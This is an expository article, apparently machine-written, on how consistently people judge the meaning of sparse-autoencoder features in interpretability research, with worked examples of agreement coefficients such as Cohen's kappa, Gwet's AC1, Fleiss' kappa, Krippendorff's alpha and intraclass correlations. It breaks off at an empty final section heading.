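# Inter-rater reliability of human judgments about neural network features

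## Feature interpretations and the people who judge them

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which people judging the same items give the same judgments or put the items in the same order. In research on neural networks, the items are often features, which are units of a network's internal activity that may each stand for one concept. A person looks at the evidence about a feature and says what it means, or that it has no clear meaning, and a second person looking at the same evidence may disagree.

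The practice comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by studying its internal workings. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that people choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Someone therefore has to examine the trained model and judge what it has learned, and research conclusions depend on these judgments. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued that the typical feature they had extracted from a small language model is interpretable. Part of their evidence came from one co-author, who scored 162 features and neurons blind. They also used automated measures, but wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment.

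Decisions about single features depend on the same kind of reading. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Some of these features seemed to concern deception, security flaws in code or biological weapons. Anyone who wants to use such a feature to detect such content has to trust that its label is accurate.

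### From activations to a label

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each piece of input, every neuron produces a number called its activation. In a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For years, researchers examined neurons by hand to find out what each one responds to. They found that some track quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

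A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. One half, the encoder, turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list of numbers *f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*) and so on, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction in the space of activations, and each *f* is the strength of that direction for the given input. Training reduces both the error in the rebuilt activations and a penalty on the total size of the *f*'s. The penalty drives most of the *f*'s to zero. The units in the long list are called latents. Bricken and colleagues mainly studied an SAE that rewrote 512 neurons as 4,096 latents. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million latents,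 and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a token.

"Feature" is a less precise term than "latent". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use it for several different objects inside a model. A feature may be a neuron, a direction or a latent, and people who judge features encounter all three.

An SAE's latents come without interpretations. For example, one latent in the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues was identified only by its number, 3450. To interpret a latent, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and records the latent's activation on every token. The researcher then reads the passages in which it is active, called its activating examples, on a dashboard, a page that also shows a histogram of activation strengths and a list of the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. The examples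 that strongly activated number 3450 were in Arabic script. "Arabic script" is a better label for it than "Arabic" because the latent also fires on Farsi and Urdu.

That short text, called an explanation or label, is a hypothesis about the feature. Bricken and colleagues tested this hypothesis. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The feature does not fire on some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", on which a different feature fires. It also makes the model more likely to predict Arabic characters, and removing it worsens the model's predictions of Arabic text.

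Few features can be tested this cleanly. A computer can recognize Arabic script from its characters, and Bricken and colleagues say they chose this feature and a few others because they were easy to analyze. They note that a comparable test for text about fantasy games would be hard to construct. For that kind of text, the evidence depends on how a person or a language model interprets the examples.

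Researchers also combine features into circuits, which are sets of connected features that they believe carry out a task together. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) presents a circuit for making a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause separates them. Researchers explain how a circuit works using the labels of its features, so one bad label can make the whole explanation wrong.

### What researchers ask people to judge

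In some studies, people rate how interpretable a feature is. The co-author who scored features for Bricken and colleagues used a 14-point rubric. He first formed an interpretation, then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in it, up to 5 for how well the most active tokens fitted it, up to 3 for how well the output effects fitted it, and up to 3 for how specific it was. A feature with some ill-fitting output effects could regain a point if those effects were clearly separate in size from the fitting ones. The sample excluded 460 latents, out of 4,096, because they were never or almost never active, so claims about "the typical feature" apply only to the rest. Other scales are simpler, such as the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where crowdworkers rated each feature from 0 to 100.

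In a naming task, a person describes in their own words what the feature responds to. Naming is often combined with rating. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters decided whether the feature had an explanation, typed it in if so, and then chose "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for interpretability. Two people can both choose "Yes" based on quite different explanations, and this would count as agreement if only the ratings were compared.

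A person can also use an existing explanation to predict where a feature will be active on new inputs. Three annotators did this for 30 latents in *C²R* (2026), making 450 predictions each. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, dropped the explanation. Their participants saw five short passages, four of which activated a latent, and had to pick out the fifth; guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The task reflects their view that a latent is interpretable if a person can grasp it well enough to tell activating from non-activating examples, whether or not a short phrase exists for it. A rater who requires such a phrase would reject some of the latents that pass their test.

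Finally, a person may accept or reject a proposal from another person or a machine. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated the plausibility of proposed interpretations of 40 features, and a rating of at least 4 counted as a pass. A person may also judge whether features are relevant. For example, someone reviewing a circuit that predicts a person's profession from a biography might have to separate the features that concern profession from those that concern gender, and discard the latter.

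### Reliability and validity

Intra-rater reliability is the degree to which one person repeats their own judgment of the same item later. The difference from inter-rater reliability is easiest to see in a model of labeling from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). Suppose an item *j* has a meaning *μⱼ* that raters broadly share. Rater *i* reads it in their own way, as

*μᵢⱼ* = *μⱼ* + *δᵢⱼ*,

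where *δᵢⱼ* is a stable difference of outlook. On a particular occasion the answer may also stray from what the rater intended, through a lapse of attention for instance. Lapses lower both kinds of reliability. Stable differences lower only agreement between people: a strict rater and a lenient one can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree every week.

Measuring inter-rater reliability requires at least two people to judge the same items separately, and some well-known ratings of SAE features do not meet that condition. Bricken and colleagues had one rater. The first experiment in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* had five raters, but they divided 150 features among themselves, so only one person rated each feature. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors inspected 30 features from each SAE together.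 They acknowledge relying heavily on subjective judgment and expect some errors. When two people rate the same items separately, coefficients such as Cohen's kappa measure their agreement after allowing for chance.

A judgment is valid if it is true of the network, and agreement between raters does not establish that. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) shows this with a feature of the open model Llama 3.1 that had the machine-written label "references to coffee". The feature fires on the letters "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". When the researchers turned it strongly down and had the model continue a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

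Suppose three people see a dashboard for this feature on which all twenty examples happen to be about coffee. All three label the feature "coffee", and they give the same label a month later. Their labels have perfect inter-rater and intra-rater reliability but are wrong, because all three people drew the natural conclusion from the same unrepresentative examples. Comparing their labels could not reveal the mistake, but an example containing "coffin" would.

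Disagreement reveals more about error than agreement does, at least for yes-or-no questions with a right answer. If two raters disagree about 20 features out of 100, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them, so low reliability limits how accurate they can be on average. High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because raters who agree about all 100 features could have made anywhere from 0 to 200 mistakes.

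People could agree perfectly about a feature that another training run of the same SAE would not find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of one large SAE's features recurred when they changed nothing but the random starting point. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, however, reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features, on a scale where 1 is identical. According to Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the features that do recur carry most of the useful signal.

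### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from the raters. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers sorted SAE features by whether machine-written explanations fitted them and, if not, why not. Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from .481 to .663, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts differed mainly in strictness, so one might judge a feature well explained while another called it noise. Only 33 features had labels from more than one expert. The software was also designed to steer the experts toward ambiguous cases, so agreement on ordinary features could well be higher.

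Interpretations also depend on what the rater knows. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires only on certain strings of base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They noticed that one fragment decodes to six spaces, and worked out that these strings encode ordinary text. A rater who had never decoded base64 would label the feature "base64", which is correct but too broad. *Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges that the choice of annotators influenced its ratings, and that ratings from a truly random sample of people would probably vary more.

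Raters who see a feature the same way can still disagree if their instructions differ. The raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* looked for an explanation "in particular" of the highest activating examples. Raters in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) chose from the same three answers, but they were asked whether the feature is mostly monosemantic (has mostly one meaning), and their examples came from the full range of activation. A feature with a clear theme in its highest activating examples but no clear theme at lower activations could get a "Yes" in the first study and a "No" in the second. Agreement can also vary with the question within a single study. The two researchers in *From Input to Output* agreed on 92.5% of their pass-or-fail decisions about plausibility but on only 70.0% of the "relation labels" they assigned to the same features.

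Raters' judgments can also depend on which examples they consider. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues describe a well-known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge, while the weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives a false sense of security. In defense of the name, strong activations generally have larger effects on a model's predictions, which is why Bricken and colleagues think it matters most to get those right. Two raters could therefore agree about every example but disagree about the name "Golden Gate Bridge" because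 one gives more weight to the strong activations.

The order of reading may also affect judgments. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one of the three experts read a summary of the machine-written explanations before the examples. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanations, but later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. This happened with three features. The other two experts, who read the examples first, had no such reversals. An order effect is plausible, but three experts are too few to establish it.

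Sometimes raters disagree because of the feature itself. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" and found that it also fires on exposure in photography. One rater might write "danger", another "photography", and a third "the word 'exposure'". The third label is the best, but the first two also describe something the feature responds to, and stricter instructions would not make the feature narrower. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature merges several concepts or the automated label was poor.

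How much disagreement between experts matters depends on how their judgments are used. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three experts each labeled about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgments to all 16,384 features of the SAE. The totals for well-explained features were 8,403, 7,567 and 7,319, so a claim that about half the features have good explanations would hold whichever expert's labels were used, even if the experts disagreed about which features those were. The totals for explanations that miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment, varied much more. They were 70, 1,187 and 820, extrapolated from three, six and four hand-made labels.

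## How agreement between raters is calculated

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If two people judge 100 features and reach the same verdict on 88, their percent agreement is 88%. However, raters can have high percent agreement without having noticed any of the same things.

The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes on measurement in medicine, gives an example with three invented observers who each answer yes or no about 100 people. Observer A says yes 20 times. Observer B also says yes 20 times, including to 10 of the same people, so A and B agree about 80 people. Observer C says no to everyone and also agrees with A about 80 people. Percent agreement can therefore be the same for an observer who picks out many of the same cases and one who answers without looking. Similarly, if a careful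 rater finds 90 of 100 latents interpretable, someone who clicks "interpretable" every time without reading a dashboard will agree with that rater 90% of the time.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the raters use each answer. Two people who each independently say yes to half of the items should agree on about 50% of them. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, calculate that this rises to 58% if both say yes 70% of the time, and to 82% if both say yes 90% of the time. An observed agreement of 88% is therefore far above chance if both raters split their answers evenly, but only slightly above it if both say yes 90% of the time.

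Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) write in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that nearly all specialists consider percent agreement the most flawed index because it doesn't account for chance agreement. The specialists disagree about how to estimate chance agreement, and most of the competing coefficients differ mainly in that estimate.

### Cohen's kappa

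The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known correction in 1960. Let *Pₒ* be the share of items on which the raters actually agree. Let *Pₑ* be the share on which they would agree if each kept their own frequency of yes and no but answered independently of the other. If one rater says yes to a share *a* of the items and the other to a share *b*, then

*Pₑ* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The product *ab* is the chance that both say yes, and the other product is the chance that both say no. With more than two categories, there is one such product for each category. The raters' agreement beyond chance is *Pₒ* − *Pₑ*. It could be at most 1 − *Pₑ*, if they agreed on everything. Cohen's kappa is the achieved excess as a fraction of the possible excess:

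κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*).

Kappa falls below 0 when raters agree less often than independent raters would. For observers A and B in the York example, *Pₑ* is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.37. For A and C, *Pₑ* is 0.80, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with any colleague whose answers vary.

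The same percentage agreement can correspond to different kappas, depending on how often raters choose each label. The 92.5% agreement on plausibility in *From Input to Output* would be a kappa of about 0.85 if each researcher had judged half of the interpretations plausible, but about 0.58 if each had judged 90% of them plausible.

### One level of agreement, two kappas

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 features is interpretable, then do the same for 100 features from a different SAE. One sample is skewed, with both raters finding most features interpretable, and the other is balanced, with each rater finding half of them interpretable.

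| | Skewed sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say interpretable | 84 | 44 |
| Only the first rater says interpretable | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second rater says interpretable | 6 | 6 |
| Neither says interpretable | 4 | 44 |
| Observed agreement, *Pₒ* | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement, *Pₑ* | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In the skewed sample, each rater says "interpretable" 90 times, so *Pₑ* = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and κ = (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. In the balanced sample, each rater says it 50 times, so *Pₑ* = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and κ = (0.88 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.76. The raters disagree about twelve features in both samples, but kappa is more than twice as high in the balanced one.

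When nearly all items belong to one category, raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Chance agreement is high in this case, so a few disagreements remove most of the possible improvement over chance. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this effect in their 1990 paper *High agreement but low kappa*, and statisticians now call it the prevalence paradox.

Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from the number. The University of York notes include a simple model that helps here. Suppose that a share *p* of the features really is interpretable, and that each rater is right about any given feature with probability *q*, independently of the other rater. Then

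κ = *p*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)/(1 − 2*q*)²].

For any fixed rater accuracy between chance and perfect, kappa is largest when half the features are interpretable and falls toward zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Both samples in the table fit this model if each rater is right 93.6% of the time, with a base rate of 50% for the balanced counts and about 96% for the skewed ones. The raters could therefore be equally accurate in both samples, so kappa alone does not measure how good they are.

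The low kappa does, however, reflect how unreliable the rejections are. Under the same model, each rater in the skewed sample rejects ten features, about six of them by mistake. Anyone who discarded the features that one of these raters rejected would therefore be discarding mostly interpretable ones, and the 88% agreement does not show this. The model assumes that raters are equally accurate about both kinds of feature, which the York notes acknowledge is a very strong assumption. Raters who see a pattern too readily, for example, would make most of their mistakes on the uninterpretable features.

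The paradox also occurs in practice. In *Demo*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge answers from medical chatbots. Few answers recommended laboratory tests or a specialist. A Llama model and an OLMo model agreed 97.58% of the time on whether an answer did so, but their kappa was 0.000. OLMo and a Qwen model agreed less often, 96.24% of the time, but their kappa was 0.375 because they agreed more on which answers made such a recommendation. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. If two raters give every item the same single score, *Pₒ* and *Pₑ* are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, so kappa is undefined and a reported zero is only a convention.

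Raters can avoid a low kappa even when a category is rare. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three expert raters judged 200 model responses. About 5% of their labels marked a refusal, and the raters agreed 97.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. When they judged the language of the response, one label made up 99.3% of the labels. They agreed 99.0% of the time, but the average pairwise kappa was only 0.17. The experts could recognize the rare refusals, but the language judgments included hardly any exceptions that could test the same skill.

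### The argument over Gwet's AC1

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, so some statisticians have looked for a replacement. The most popular candidate comes from Kilem Gwet. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) begins with a table of 125 people whom two raters sort into two categories. Both raters choose "plus" for 118 people, they disagree about seven, and they never agree on a "minus". Their agreement is 94.4%, but a close relative of Cohen's kappa is −0.03. Gwet thinks that reliability in such a case should be high and that the estimate of chance agreement must be wrong.

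He proposes another account of guessing. A rater knows the right answer for some items and flips a coin for the rest. Agreement by chance happens when at least one rater has flipped a coin and the answers match anyway, which they will do half the time. Nobody can observe which answers were coin flips, so Gwet estimates their frequency from how evenly the answers are spread. If π is the average share of yes answers, he takes the probability that at least one rater guessed to be 4π(1 − π). This is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Half of it is the chance agreement:

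*Pₑ* = 2π(1 − π), and AC1 = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*).

In the skewed sample π is 0.9, chance agreement is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.88 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.85. In the balanced sample π is 0.5, chance agreement is 0.50, and AC1 is 0.76, the same as kappa. AC1 is therefore higher in the skewed sample, while kappa is higher in the balanced one. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, the chance term for *K* categories is the sum of π(1 − π) over the categories, divided by *K* − 1, and it never exceeds 0.5.

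There is a reasonable case for AC1. Cohen's baseline assumes that raters answer every item independently of each other, which poorly describes two researchers who find most features obvious and hesitate over a few. Gwet shows that under his coin-flipping model, AC1 is closer to the true reliability than kappa is when one category is very common. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) also cites simulations in which AC1 often had a lower sampling variance than several versions of kappa when more than two raters gave yes-or-no answers. The study of vision-language models above used AC1 as its main coefficient because its categories were skewed.

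Vach and Gerke make what seems to me a decisive objection to AC1 as a *substitute*

 for kappa. The quantity 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters with the same frequencies will *disagree*. As Vach and Gerke point out, AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a fixed level of agreement it rises as one category becomes more common. Two raters who each say yes to 90% of features at random, without looking at them, would have an expected kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Raters can do even worse than that. If each rejects ten features out of 100 and they never reject the same one, they agree on 80, the lowest number possible at those frequencies. Their kappa is −0.11, but their AC1 is 0.76, the same as for the balanced sample, where the raters agreed on 44 rejections.

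The argument from bias is weaker than it looks, because Gwet measures bias against a "true" reliability that he defines within his own model. Vach and Gerke find it unsurprising that the coefficient he derived from that model comes closest to this value. Other statisticians deny that the paradox needs correcting. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes a reply to Gwet's view by Kraemer and colleagues, who consider it well known that high reliability is very hard to achieve in a very homogeneous population. If almost all features are alike, raters have few differences to detect.

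AC1 values are also misleading when people interpret them with verbal scales made for kappa. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.630 and an AC1 of 0.885 on the same decisions, so their agreement was "substantial" by kappa but "almost perfect" by AC1.

Kappa is the better guide to whether raters can tell interpretable features from uninterpretable ones, and the AC1 of 0.85 in the skewed sample is misleading on that question. If the claim is only that most features in the sample are interpretable, neither coefficient matters much, since both raters put the share at 90%. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting the raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. They also suggest looking at agreement on positive and negative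 answers separately, which explains the low kappa in the skewed sample better than a third coefficient would. In that sample, when one rater says "interpretable" the other agrees 93% of the time (84 out of 90), but when one says "not interpretable" the other agrees only 40% of the time (4 out of 10). In the balanced sample both figures are 88%.

### Ordered scales

On a scale such as "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", some disagreements are worse than others. Ordinary kappa gives a "Yes" against a "Maybe" the same weight as a "Yes" against a "No". Weighted kappa gives each pair of answers *i* and *j* a penalty *wᵢⱼ*, which is zero when the answers match:

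κ*w* = 1 − (Σ *wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ*)/(Σ *wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ*).

Here *oᵢⱼ* is the share of items that received answer *i* from one rater and *j* from the other, and *eᵢⱼ* is the share expected if the raters were independent. Linear weights are proportional to the number of steps between the answers, so the penalty for a "Yes" against a "No" is twice the penalty for a "Yes" against a "Maybe". Quadratic weights are proportional to the square of that number, so the penalty is four times as large. If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa.

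The choice of weights can change kappa a lot. In an example from the University of York notes, a doctor and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 patients in one of four categories from poor to excellent. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Combining "poor" with "fair" raised the unweighted kappa to 0.19, and also combining "good" with "excellent" raised it to 0.31. Researchers should therefore choose the weights and categories in advance and report them. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to choose the weights, though according to the York notes this probably doesn't happen much in practice.

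Weighted kappa suits two raters who both judge every feature on an ordered scale. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that it needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the size of the scale. It also requires the middle answer to fall between the answers on either side of it. If one rater uses "Maybe" for a partly interpretable feature and another uses it for a chemistry feature they do not feel qualified to judge, "Maybe" does not consistently mean something between "No" and "Yes", and changing the weights cannot fix this.

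### More than two raters

With three or more raters, one can calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair and report the range, as Kim and colleagues did for their three experts. Fleiss' kappa gives a single figure instead. Suppose *r* raters judge each of *n* features, and *rᵢₖ* of them put feature *i* in category *k*. The share of rater pairs that agree about feature *i* is

*Aᵢ* = Σₖ *rᵢₖ*(*rᵢₖ* − 1) / [*r*(*r* − 1)].

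If two of three raters say "interpretable" and one does not, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so *Aᵢ* is 1/3. *Pₒ* is the average of *Aᵢ* over all features. Fleiss calculated chance agreement, *Pₑ*, from the pooled answers of all raters. If *pₖ* is the share of all ratings that fall in category *k*, then *Pₑ* = Σ *pₖ*², and Fleiss' kappa is again (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*).

Because of the pooling, the raters need not be the same people for every feature, as long as each feature receives the same number of ratings. This suits crowdwork, where a different group of three may judge each feature. Pooling also keeps kappa from rising when one rater is stricter than another. If all twelve disagreements in the skewed sample ran in one direction, the lenient rater would accept 96 features and the strict one 84. The pooled kappa would stay at 0.33, but Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.33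 to 0.36, because raters who accept features at different rates should agree less often by chance. Feinstein and Cicchetti counted this rise as a second paradox, since a consistent difference in strictness produces a higher kappa than the same number of scattered disagreements.

Software often prints a standard error for Fleiss' kappa, which people use to calculate a confidence interval. Gwet argues in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the usual large-sample formula is not valid for this purpose, and he provides another.

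### Missing ratings and sets of labels

Studies with human raters rarely produce a complete grid. People skip features, run out of time, or judge only the part of the sample assigned to them. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, allows for this. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*.

The observed disagreement *Dₒ* is based on the average distance between ratings within each feature. These averages are then averaged over features, with each feature weighted by its number of ratings. The expected disagreement *Dₑ* is the average distance between any two ratings in the collection, regardless of feature. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. A feature with only one rating is excluded because there is no second rating to compare it with.

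In a small example, three raters judge four features. The first feature gets yes and yes, the second gets yes, no and yes, and the third gets no and no. The fourth gets a single yes, so it is excluded. Seven ratings remain, four yes and three no. The raters disagree only on the second feature, where two of the three pairs of ratings differ. That feature has three of the seven ratings, so *Dₒ* = (3/7) × (2/3) = 2/7. Two ratings drawn at random from the seven differ with probability 2 × (4 × 3)/(7 × 6) = 4/7, which is *Dₑ*. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/7)/(4/7) = 0.50.

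With complete data and unordered categories, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Menzner and Leidner show that the two differ only by a small-sample adjustment that shrinks as the number of ratings grows. Alpha is 0.34 for the skewed sample and 0.76 for the balanced one, so switching to it does not avoid the prevalence paradox. Alpha also does not correct for ratings that are missing for a reason. For example, if people skip the features they find confusing, the remaining ratings will agree more than a complete set would have.

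The distance can also be a squared difference, which suits numerical scores, or a distance between sets, which suits tasks where a rater may attach several tags to one feature. Suppose one rater tags a feature "bridges" and "San Francisco" and another tags it only "bridges", from a list of 20 possible tags. They agree on 19 of the 20 tags, so a distance that counts every tag equally is 0.05. Jaccard distance, which ignores tags that neither rater used, is 0.5, because the raters share one of the two tags they used between them.

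Counting joint omissions as agreement can overstate how well raters agree. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animal they see, but they will all agree that there is no elephant, and a longer list of absent animals raises their raw agreement. Alpha's chance correction prevents this by giving no weight to a tag that nobody uses. The AC1 version of the same calculation gives an unused tag full weight and counts it as perfect agreement, so adding irrelevant tags to the list can raise the coefficient.

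### Scores and the intraclass correlation

Some studies collect scores, such as the 0-to-100 ratings in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Ordinary kappa is of little use for these, because a 71 and a 72 would count as a disagreement. A common choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is a ratio of variances. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, write it as

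ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance within a feature is the spread of the scores that different raters give it. If raters differ by a few points while features differ by fifty, the ICC is close to 1. If the features all have similar average scores, the ICC will be low even when raters differ by only a few points, for much the same reason that kappa is low in the skewed sample.

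Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss distinguished several forms of the ICC in 1979, and the right one depends on who rated what. In the one-way form, ICC(1,1), each feature has its own set of raters. A low score may then mean a poor feature or a strict rater, and the analysis cannot separate strictness from other noise. In the two-way forms the same raters score every feature, so one can estimate how strict each rater is. Let *F* be the variance between features, *R* the variance between raters' average levels, and *E* the variance left over. Then

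ICC(2,1) = *F*/(*F* + *R* + *E*) and ICC(3,1) = *F*/(*F* + *E*).

ICC(2,1) is for raters who represent a larger group, and it falls when some raters consistently score higher than others. ICC(3,1) is for a fixed set of raters when such differences do not matter. Shrout and Fleiss also defined versions for the average of several raters' scores, and these give higher values.

A Pearson correlation, which many papers report, does not reflect whether one rater scores consistently higher than another. Suppose one rater gives five features scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a stricter rater gives the same features 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is exactly 1. Yet if a score of 70 or more counts as "interpretable", the first rater accepts three features and the stricter rater accepts one, so they would report quite different shares of interpretable features from the same SAE.

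Different forms of the ICC measure the two kinds of agreement. The features' average scores run from 40 to 80, with a variance of 250. The raters' averages are 70 and 50, with a variance of 200, and there is no residual variance. ICC(3,1) is therefore 250/250 = 1, and ICC(2,1) is 250/450 = 0.56. If a different pair of people had rated each feature and given the same scores, the one-way form would apply and would give 0.43. The value of 1 is relevant to choosing the best few features to study, while 0.56 is relevant to a claim about how many features are interpretable.

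The choice of ICC form can also affect how a published result should be interpreted. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the stability of automated scores, including one that shows how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its explanation. They repeated the scoring with five random draws of activating examples and used the one-way ICC. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the ICC was −0.02, meaning that scores varied at least as much between draws as between features. But the average score over all features also changed, from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and a one-way ICC counts such a shift as noise. The ICC could therefore be low partly because some draws were easier or harder overall. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a uniform shift would not change how the features ranked, yet the ten or twenty highest-scoring features in one draw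 overlapped with those in another about as little as chance would predict.

Papers differ in how they name the forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), so a paper should state its formula. Van der Ben and colleagues describe ICC(2,1) as a model with fixed conditions, whereas Shrout and Fleiss use that name for the form with raters drawn at random.

### The uncertainty of kappa

A kappa from 100 features is an estimate, and another 100 features from the same SAE would give a somewhat different value. The University of York notes give an approximate standard error for *n* items:

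SE(κ) = √(*Pₒ*(1 − *Pₒ*)/*n*)/(1 − *Pₑ*).

The numerator is the standard error of percent agreement, which is √(0.88 × 0.12/100) = 0.0325 for both samples in the worked example. Dividing by 1 − *Pₑ* gives 0.0325/0.18 = 0.18 for the skewed sample and 0.0325/0.50 = 0.065 for the balanced one. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so it runs from 0.63 to 0.89 for the balanced sample and from −0.02 to 0.69 for the skewed one, which is too wide to rule out much.

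The approximation treats *Pₑ* as known, although it too is estimated from the sample. A fuller formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969 gives a standard error of 0.15 for the skewed sample and the same 0.065 as before for the balanced one. The interval for the skewed sample then runs from 0.04 to 0.62. The raters would have to judge between 500 and 800 features, depending on the formula, to estimate the skewed sample's kappa as precisely as the balanced sample's.

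Researchers can gain precision with less work by deliberately including more of the rare category, for example by adding features that a first rater found uninterpretable. The kappa then describes the enriched sample, and the York notes warn that it will be larger than the kappa for the population the features came from.

Small samples also make comparisons between raters unreliable. In the study by Kim and colleagues, no two experts rated more than 33 of the same features. Even if two experts' yes-or-no answers were evenly split and they agreed on 80% of 33 features, their kappa of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.14. The gap of 0.18 between the lowest and highest pairs in the study could easily be due to which features the experts happened to share. The standard error also covers only how kappa might vary if the same two people judged other features, and two other people might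 agree much more or much less.

### Which coefficient fits which judgment

| Type of judgment | Who rates what | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable or not, or other unordered categories | The same two raters judge every feature | Cohen's kappa, with the full table of counts |
| Ordered scale, such as "Yes", "Maybe", "No" | The same two raters judge every feature | Weighted kappa, with weights fixed in advance |
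| Unordered categories | Three or more ratings per feature, the same number for each, possibly from different people | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any of the above with missing ratings, or several labels per feature | Two or more raters | Krippendorff's alpha, with a suitable distance |
| Numerical score | Different raters for each feature | ICC(1,1) |
| Numerical score whose level matters | The same raters score every feature | ICC(2,1) |
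| Numerical score used only to rank features | The same raters score every feature | ICC(3,1) |

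## Studies in which people rate whether a feature is interpretable

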